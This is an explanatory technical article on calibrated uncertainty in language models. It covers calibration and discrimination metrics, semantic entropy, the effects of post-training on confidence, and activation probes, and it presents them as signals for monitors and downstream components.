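# Exposing the Calibrated Uncertainty of AI Systems to Monitors and Downstream Components

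## What calibrated uncertainty is and who would use it

Calibrated uncertainty is a numerical estimate of how likely a prediction is to be wrong that matches how often such predictions are wrong. Weather forecasters have long worked to this standard. It should rain on about three in ten of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is an AI system that produces text one fragment at a time by assigning probabilities to what could come next. It holds this kind of information about its own answers, but it usually outputs only the answers.

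A hospital might use a language model to answer questions from its drug reference. A nurse asks for the highest safe daily dose of an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys, and the model replies with a figure in milligrams. A second program copies the figure into a draft order. This program is a downstream component, meaning that it takes another component's output as its input. A monitor, which might be a smaller model or a pharmacist, receives every draft and can hold it back.

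If the order program receives the figure alone, it can only fill in the form. With a reliable probability of error as well, it can fill in the form when that probability is 1%, and check the dosing table, query a larger model, or ask the nurse for the patient's weight when it is 25%. The probability also helps a monitor choose what to review. A pharmacist with time to check thirty of five hundred drafts can pick the thirty most likely to be wrong, and can weigh the chance of an error against the consequences of a delay.

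A verdict given without its probability hides differences that matter to whoever acts on it. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that reads eye scans for retinal disease. It labels a scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and a scan with a 30% chance both as "not diseased", though a doctor would probably order further tests for the second patient only. Software can also act on uncertainty. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions), and a larger, more expensive model chooses the action instead when the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that an agent should use its uncertainty to decide when to search for information and how far to trust what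 it finds.

Accurately predicting a failure does not by itself make an intervention effective, as *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) points out about agents. Passing the question to the larger model does not help if that model would give the same wrong dose.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a probability that a given output is correct, however one obtains it: from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, from its internal activity, or from a percentage it writes out. Confidence is calibrated if, of all outputs with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Writing Y = 1 for a correct output, Y = 0 for a wrong one and c for the confidence, the condition is

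$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value p that occurs. This is a property of a collection of outputs. A single answer is just right or wrong.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model can be perfectly calibrated without it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which 30 answers are wrong. Suppose instead that it assigns 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 57 are correct, and 0.325 to the other 40, of which 13 are correct. It is still perfectly calibrated, because 57/60 is 0.95 and 13/40 is 0.325. A user who discards the 40 low-confidence answers now cuts the error rate from 30% to 5%, but loses 13 of the 70 correct answers.

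Three measures capture the difference. All of them need only a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for each output. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N outputs into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin B<sub>m</sub> by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

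The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with half credit for ties:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

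Here c<sup>+</sup> is the confidence assigned to the correct output and c<sup>−</sup> is the confidence assigned to the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

The table applies the measures to the two models above and to a third. The third model sorts the answers into the same two groups as the second but inflates its confidence in each group.

| Confidence on the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
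|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on 60, 0.325 on 40 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 on 60, 0.80 on 40 | 0.21 | 0.207 | 0.86 |

ECE is the same for the first and second models, and AUROC is the same for the second and third. The Brier score reflects both faults because it equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recounts this decomposition, which is due to Murphy (1973). With 70 of 100 answers correct, the base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The first model has no penalty and no credit. The second has a credit of about 0.094. The third has the same credit, but a penalty of 0.091 cancels nearly all of it.

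Another weakness of ECE is its sensitivity to binning. Lin and colleagues note that the result depends on the number of bins and on whether they have equal width or equal numbers of cases, and that these choices can change which of two methods scores better.

Yona and colleagues collected published results on models' discrimination on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only from about 0.95 upwards. The exact losses are specific to the simulation, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.95 is wide enough that the conclusion probably does not depend on the simulation's details.

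Researchers disagree about which property should take priority. Yona and colleagues want studies of factual error to put discrimination first, because calibration averages over the mistakes that matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences equally. Which property matters more largely depends on who or what receives the confidence scores. The pharmacist who can make only thirty checks needs just a good ranking, while the order program needs accurate probabilities because it compares the chance of an error with the cost of another lookup. A calibrated score that never varies would help neither.

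### Proper scoring rules and log odds

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer is correct with probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at q = p and nowhere else. Not every reasonable-looking score behaves this way. Take the plain distance between report and outcome. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, an honest 0.7 costs 0.42 on average and a false claim of certainty costs 0.30, so the score favours exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which charges the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what in fact happened, is also proper, and it punishes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true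 outcome approaches zero. Developers also use proper scores as rewards in training.

Log odds are easier to combine than probabilities. The log odds of p are log(p/(1−p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.70 and 2.94 at 0.95, using natural logarithms. Each independent piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Suppose the dose in the hospital example starts with a 70% chance of being correct, and an automatic check passes correct doses four times as often as wrong ones. A pass adds log 4, or 1.39, to the 0.85, giving about 2.23, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. The addition is valid only if the check does not tend to err on the same cases as the model.

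### Faithful to the model or calibrated to the facts

A confidence percentage that a model writes out can be wrong for two reasons. The model's internal confidence may be higher than its accuracy warrants, or the written percentage may not match that internal confidence. Written percentages are faithful if they match the model's internal confidence, and calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct.

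A confidence report can be faithful without being calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose a model would give the same answer ninety times if asked the same question a hundred times, and it reports 90% confidence. The report is faithful, but if only 60% of such answers are correct, it is not calibrated. If a model's internal confidence ranges from 0.4 to 0.99, but it always writes "70%" and is right 70% of the time, its reports are calibrated but not faithful. The philosopher Rosa (2026) makes a related distinction in *Can machines be uncertain?* between a system's own uncertainty and the uncertainty in its information. A person can be completely sure that aliens live on some distant planet when the evidence leaves the matter open, or can doubt their ability to learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that they can.

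To measure faithfulness, *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into its separate assertions. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two, the second less decisive than the first. With dec(A<sub>n</sub>) for how decisive assertion n sounds and conf(A<sub>n</sub>) for the model's internal confidence in it, both between 0 and 1, the score over N assertions is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

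The formula contains no term for truth, so a developer can train a model towards faithful reports without knowing which answers are correct, whereas training for calibration needs that information. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses this property.

Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness the more attainable goal because it depends only on what is inside the model. However, there is no agreed way to measure a model's internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured confidence in the same written-out reasoning in three ways. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 based on the model's hidden states, 0.61 based on its token probabilities (tokens are the fragments of text a model produces) and 0.70 based on the agreement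 of repeated samples. Some of the difference may come from scaling, because the token measure is an average log-probability that the team divided by eight and clipped to between 0 and 1. Even so, whether a model is judged unfaithful depends partly on which measure is used.

A faithful report is useful to a monitor even when it is overconfident. If outputs with a reported confidence of 0.9 are correct 60% of the time, the monitor can learn to read 0.9 as 0.6. But it can't recover the differences between cases from a report that is always 70%.

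### Confidence in which claim?

A confidence is the probability that a particular claim is true, and it is easy to misuse when the claim isn't stated. The dose may be correct even though the order program has no authority to place an order for that patient. Instructions for making a poison may be harmful because they are accurate. "This answer is correct", "this action is allowed" and "this text is harmful" therefore have separate probabilities, and a high probability for one doesn't mean the others are likely. Testing calibration requires separate labelled cases for each claim, with an answer key for the first, a record of permissions for the second, and judgments under a written policy for the third.

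Even a small change to a claim can change the probability that it is true. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from official life tables. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than it should have. On average, they claimed 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92.0%.

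An agent can be calibrated on each step of a task and still be miscalibrated on the whole task. Lin and colleagues imagine a two-step task in which a single fair coin flip determines the outcome of both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task. But the task's true probability of success is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails.

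The number also doesn't show why the model is unsure. A model can report the same 0.6 because it can't tell which patient the nurse means or because it doesn't know the drug. The first problem calls for asking the nurse, and the second calls for a search.

### Why calibration on one set of questions can fail on another

A model's confidence is calibrated for a particular population of cases, and it can become miscalibrated when that population changes, which is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter. No theorem guarantees that a model that is well calibrated on its test data will stay so on data that differ in some important way.

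Michael and colleagues report averages that show how this can happen with ordinary questions. Across their six question sets, models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points would correct the overall average but worsen calibration on the science quiz and the reading-comprehension set, where nearly all the models were already underconfident. The excess confidence came from harder material such as logic puzzles.

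Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well corrections to a model's probabilities work when transferred between tasks. Eight small language models acted as judges, estimating the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight kinds of task from arithmetic to code. One correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant. When it was fitted on one task and applied to another, it made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of 448 transfers. When it was fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task, the figure was 12%. A simpler correction, temperature scaling, only divides the log odds by a constant. It worsened the score in 13% of transfers when fitted on another task and 9% when fitted on the new one. The paper's summary compares the 34% with the 9%, but these figures differ in method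 as well as data. Each transfer also had only 24 test questions, so the smaller of these differences could be noise. The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model in the study. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labelled answers from the new task improved it by the same amount.

Unlabelled examples from the new task cannot replace those labels without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary worlds in which every new case looks the same, but a quarter of the answers are correct in one world and three quarters in the other. Any procedure receives identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate of the fraction correct, and that estimate is off by 0.25 or more in at least one of them.

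A shift sometimes makes the probabilities inaccurate but leaves the ranking of cases intact. Both corrections preserve that ranking, and therefore AUROC, as long as the fitted slope is positive, so a monitor that only needs to put the most doubtful cases first may be little affected. But ranking can also fail. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5 on biomedical questions far harder than the original ones. At that level, confidence no longer indicates which answers to check, and rescaling can at best bring the numbers into line with the overall error rate.

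## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model computes probabilities whenever it writes, so the cheapest way to get a confidence is to keep those numbers. At each step the model reads the text so far and produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

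The software around the model draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software samples from the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely token.

These probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) took the logits of the option letters A to F at the end of the prompt and applied the softmax to those six alone. If B gets 0.8, the model's confidence in B is 0.8. They treat this confidence as a rough starting point, because models are often over- or underconfident.

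### Scoring a whole answer

For a longer answer, the probability of the whole string is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-probabilities add. With s<sub>i</sub> for the i-th token of the answer and x for the question,

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

This sum penalises length. A dose written in three tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.73. The same dose in a twelve-token sentence, also with 0.9 per token, has a total probability of 0.28. Dividing the sum by N removes the difference, but it can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If eleven of the twelve tokens are near certain and the dose figure has a probability of 0.3, the average log-probability is about −0.10, almost the same as when every token has a probability of 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations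 in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that length-averaging has worked in practice but has little theory behind it.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one alternative has all the probability, and largest when all are equally likely. One common score averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in the answer.

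All of these scores measure how likely the model was to write certain words, which differs from how likely its answer is to be correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked the model directly whether its answer was right. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token for "True" in response. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt starts with up to twenty example questions with known answers. It then lists ten sampled answers to the new question, repeats the most probable one and gives the options (a) true and (b) false. The score is the probability of "a".

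### Counting meanings instead of strings

The probability of a string is usually lower than the probability of its meaning. If a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" 0.4, the probability that it answers Paris is at least 0.9. Entropy over strings can likewise overstate uncertainty about the answer. If the remaining 0.1 goes to "Rome", the entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings. A monitor that relied on the entropy over strings would flag the model as uncertain, even though most of that entropy comes from phrasing.

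Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. To compute it for the dose question in the hospital example, the software asks the model the same question ten times at temperature 1. It then sorts the ten answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "1 gram", "1,000 mg" and "one gram a day" go together. Two answers belong to one group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. Suppose seven answers mean 1 gram, two mean 1.5 grams and one means 2 grams. The entropy of the split is

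$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30.

This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete, only counts answers, so it works on a model that returns nothing but text. Their standard version weights each group by the length-averaged probabilities of its answers and rescales the weights to add up to one. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well.

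The simplest confidence to take from the same samples is the share of the largest group, here 0.7. The entropy of 0.80 is not itself a confidence, and both numbers depend on how the answers are grouped. For example, one model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The second model put these in separate groups, so the answer was wrongly marked as doubtful based on its entropy.

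Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the reference passages that accompany some of these sets because the models made too few errors when given them. For each of the thirty combinations of model and question set, they took one low-temperature answer to each question as the model's answer and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

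That was a clear improvement, but 0.79 is still in the range where withholding doubtful answers meant losing many correct ones in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

### When the model repeats the same mistake

Repeated sampling can't detect an error the model makes every time. If its training data contained an outdated limit for the antibiotic, all ten samples may give the same wrong dose. The semantic entropy is then 0, and the share of the largest group is 1. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues exclude learned misconceptions, systematic failures of reasoning and deliberate deception.

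It is uncertain how many errors a model repeats consistently across answers. Semantic entropy outperformed the trained classifier, even though the classifier could in principle catch consistent errors too. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a main category of error. That inference is suggestive at best, because the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset and may have been weak.

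As one proposed remedy, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a training method that samples several answers to each question and rewards correct ones for agreeing with each other and wrong ones for disagreeing. A model trained this way should give differing answers when it doesn't know the right one. It can learn this only from questions with an answer key, so training would not correct an error that the model and the key share.

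### Why repeated answers can be calibrated at all

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the share of answers in the largest group matches how often that group's answer is right. They sampled fifty answers per question and ran more than 650 evaluations on models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

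Their explanation starts from the fact that pre-training minimises the logarithmic score of the next token, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gives its most probable answer a 70% probability on many questions but is right on 60% of them, it could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of that answer on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

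Extending the theorem to real models relies on a conjecture with partial proofs. The conjecture assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. Better calibration is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed across different meanings. To check this, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict that distribution from the question alone. On school mathematics, the models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

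The conjecture also implies that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step, because it usually doesn't know its final answer at the start. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematics became underconfident. On school problems, the largest group of answers was almost always right even when it contained a modest share of the fifty samples. Reasoning models that had also gone through later stages of training were underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

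### What post-training does to the probabilities

Most people use models that have been trained further to act as assistants, a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer rewards answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without using a separate reward model.

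OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) was an early source for the finding that post-training damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the claim that this happens even as accuracy rises. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes the mechanism in earlier work as a collapse of the output distribution, in which the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers.

The problem persists in more recent open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base versions and 0.193 after post-training. It rose to 0.220 when the prompt also used the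 chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Accuracy went from 68% to 73%.

ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama. In each family, the larger model's ECE rose at most about half as much as the smaller one's. The largest commercial models might therefore lose less calibration, but this is hard to check because their developers rarely release base versions.

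P(True) was also less well calibrated after post-training, with an average ECE on the same test of 0.10 for the base versions and 0.29 for the post-trained ones in chat format. Part of the increase depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models identical answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or inside the user's message. When the answers were presented as the model's own, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average and ECE was about 0.10 higher. A monitor that uses P(True) can avoid this effect simply by pasting the answer into the user's message.

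Researchers disagree about which kind of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The fine-tuned version stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained with DPO did not. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning keeps the proper loss and DPO drops it. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning alone made models overconfident on MMLU. It reduced the calibration error, with almost no loss of accuracy, by using label smoothing, which trains the model to give each correct token slightly less than full probability. The two results may differ because the Mistral comparison measured calibration on the meanings of free answers, while the MMLU test measured it on single option letters. The Mistral comparison also covers only one family of models,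 which is too little evidence that fine-tuning preserves calibration in general.

Post-training can also distort the frequencies of repeated answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on five target distributions, with 200 calls for each. It measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the outputs match the target. The post-trained models' average distance was larger than the base models' by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. The Mistral model is publicly described as fine-tuned without RLHF, which is further evidence that fine-tuning contributes to the distortion. Even the base models were unreliable samplers, so seven matching answers out of ten don't necessarily reflect a 70% belief.

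Ye and colleagues found that instruction tuning tended to make models more uncertain, but this need not contradict the findings above. They measured uncertainty by the number of options a list must contain to include the right answer 90% of the time. They fitted the cutoff for inclusion on labelled questions, which offsets much of a model's overconfidence, so longer lists suggest that the model's probabilities separate right options from wrong ones less well. Post-training can make a model more confident while making its confidence less informative.

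### Cost, access and performance

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared 27 scores on a task where errors have direct consequences. An agent receives a screenshot and an instruction and must click inside the target's box. They ran all 27 scores on four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, with four sets of screenshots. They ran only eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose interfaces gave no access to token probabilities. For each score that relied on repeated answers, they used five samples and treated clicks within 50 pixels of each other as answers with the same meaning.

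The table shows simple means of AUROC over 16 model-dataset pairs for the open models and 12 for the commercial ones.

| Score | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.75 | Unavailable |
| Length-averaged log-probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.72 | Unavailable |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens | None | 0.72 | Unavailable |
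| Semantic entropy, by location | Output only | Five samples | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Share of samples near the main click | Output only | Five samples | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more call | 0.58 | Unavailable |
| Stated confidence, asked once | Output only | One more call | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Probe on internal activations | Activations and labelled cases | Small, after training | 0.83 | Unavailable |

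On the open models, the summed log-probability needed no extra computation and did at least as well as five more samples. This is compatible with the earlier result for semantic entropy, because a click has few alternative phrasings for grouping by meaning to correct, and five samples give a coarse estimate. The probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, did best by a wide margin, but commercial interfaces don't give access to those activations.

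P(True) was weak on these models. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed it seemed to improve with model size, but here it averaged 0.69 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.57 on the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model ran with compressed weights, so its size may not explain the lower score.

The averages hide some complete failures. With the larger Qwen model on professional software, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.505, no better than chance, while the summed log-probability reached 0.804. Semantic entropy did about as badly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the easiest set of screenshots, at 0.507. A likely cause is that the five clicks nearly always landed together whether they were right or wrong, and repeated sampling can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. Stated confidence was just as uneven, with an AUROC on the same easy screenshots of 0.966 for Gemini 3.1 Pro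 and 0.524 for Sonnet.

Kumar and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities by fitting a mapping on labelled clicks from a fifth of the data. They also tried averaging pairs of scores after putting them on a common scale. An average beat the best single score in 19 of 64 trials on the open models and 10 of 36 on the commercial ones.

A developer can't safely choose a score based on results from a different model. For a given open model, the scores ranked similarly across sets of screenshots, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. But the rankings of the eight scores shared by the larger Qwen model and the commercial models had an average correlation of 0.08 between that model and the commercial ones, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37.

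## Confidence inside the model: where it is held and how probes read it

A language model computes token probabilities at its last step, and the results of earlier steps can reveal errors that the probabilities do not. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. A model with 50 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers has 200,000 activations for every token, but only the last layer's vector is turned into the logits for the next token.

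Probes, small classifiers that read activations, outperformed the output-based scores in the click tests by Kumar and colleagues but did worse than semantic entropy in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. How well a probe works depends on what it is trained to predict and whether the activations contain that information.

### How to build a probe

Suppose the developer of the hospital's system wants the probability that a dose is correct. The developer takes 1,000 questions that the drug reference answers, runs the model on them, and saves one activation vector per answer, for example from layer 30 at the answer's last token. Comparing each answer with the reference gives a label Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer then fits a classifier to 600 of these pairs. A common choice is logistic regression, which turns the vector h into a probability:

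$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Each weight in w sets how much one number in the vector counts, and b shifts the result up or down. The sum w·h + b is the log odds that the answer is correct. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average logarithmic score plus a penalty on large weights:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-Y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

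With 4,000 weights, a probe can fit 600 examples almost perfectly by learning coincidental patterns along with real ones, and its probabilities are then too extreme on new questions. The penalty reduces this problem, and recalibration corrects much of what remains. The developer runs the probe on 200 more questions, uses the results to fit the slope and constant of Platt scaling, and measures calibration and AUROC on the last 200.

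The labels used to train a probe determine what its output means. A probe trained on whether answers were correct estimates the probability that an answer is correct, while one trained on the model's stated confidence predicts only the confidence the model would state.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a single answer, whether the semantic entropy over many sampled answers would be high or low. The labels come from the model's own samples, so training needs no answer key, and the trained probe needs no repeated sampling. On question sets that differed from the training set, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness did. Like semantic entropy itself, they should miss errors that the model repeats every time, because those errors have low-entropy labels.

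In 2024, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that reading fixed activations is not enough. They trained a small set of added weights inside the model so that its activations better predicted whether its answers were correct. Training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform the methods they compared it with. A model could also learn to estimate the uncertainty of other models, which suggests that such estimators partly learn which questions are hard.

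### What activations add to the answer's probability

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested correctness probes on outputs longer than a single option letter. Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice exam questions, wrote calls to software tools, and summarised scientific papers in about 25 words. A summary counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference summary reached a fixed cutoff.

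Some versions of the estimator used a single layer's activations, averaged over the output's tokens. Others used 10 or 20 numbers from every layer, which give the position of that layer's average along the directions in which the activations vary most. All versions also used the model's own probability for the output. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. It did slightly better than logistic regression in early trials.

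Subramani and colleagues also introduced a measure of how useful a confidence is for decisions. Suppose a user trusts an output only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and sets t higher when errors cost more. Trusting a correct output then earns 1 − t and rejecting a wrong one earns t. The measure, called EURO, divides what the user earns by what a user with perfect knowledge would earn:

$$\mathrm{EURO}(t)=\frac{(1-t)\,N_{\text{correct and trusted}}+t\,N_{\text{wrong and rejected}}}{(1-t)\,N_{\text{correct}}+t\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

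Averaging over all thresholds gives a single score, which is 1 for perfect confidence. If half the outputs are correct, a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75, so a score in the high 0.70s is possible even when the confidence carries very little information.

The table shows means over the six models. Each cell gives smoothed ECE (lower is better), followed by average EURO (higher is better).

| Source of the confidence | Exam questions | Tool calls | Summaries |
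|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the output | 0.17 / 0.72 | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
| The same probability, rescaled on labelled outputs | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.07 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.87 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers from every layer | 0.08 / 0.81 | 0.06 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.78 |

Rescaling the output's probability was enough for good calibration, but probing the activations improved discrimination. On tool calls, the rescaled probabilities clustered near the overall success rate, while the probes' probabilities covered the whole range and raised average EURO from 0.78 to 0.88.

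The probes added almost nothing on summaries, possibly because the labels were based on word overlap with a reference. A good summary can share few words with the reference, and no activation could then reliably predict its score.

The probes needed little data and computation. For Gemma 3 12B on tool calls, most versions of the probe did better with 25 labelled examples than the rescaled probability did with 1,000. A larger Qwen model took almost 16 seconds to write each output, and running the forest on that output took 0.00007 seconds. The useful information appeared well into the computation, since probe performance on the exam questions was flat over roughly the first 40% of the layers, rose until about 65% and then levelled off.

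### Where stated confidence comes from

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn which activations influence a model's stated confidence, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model was shown a trivia question with the short answer it had given earlier, and asked to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). It had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

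The two positions in the prompt that turned out to matter are the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end, where the model produces its confidence phrase. The model cannot attend to later tokens, so the activation at the line break cannot depend on the request for a confidence, which comes after it. If changing that activation changes the stated confidence, the model computed something about its answer before the request. Alternatively, the model may work out its confidence at the colon, directly from the question and answer.

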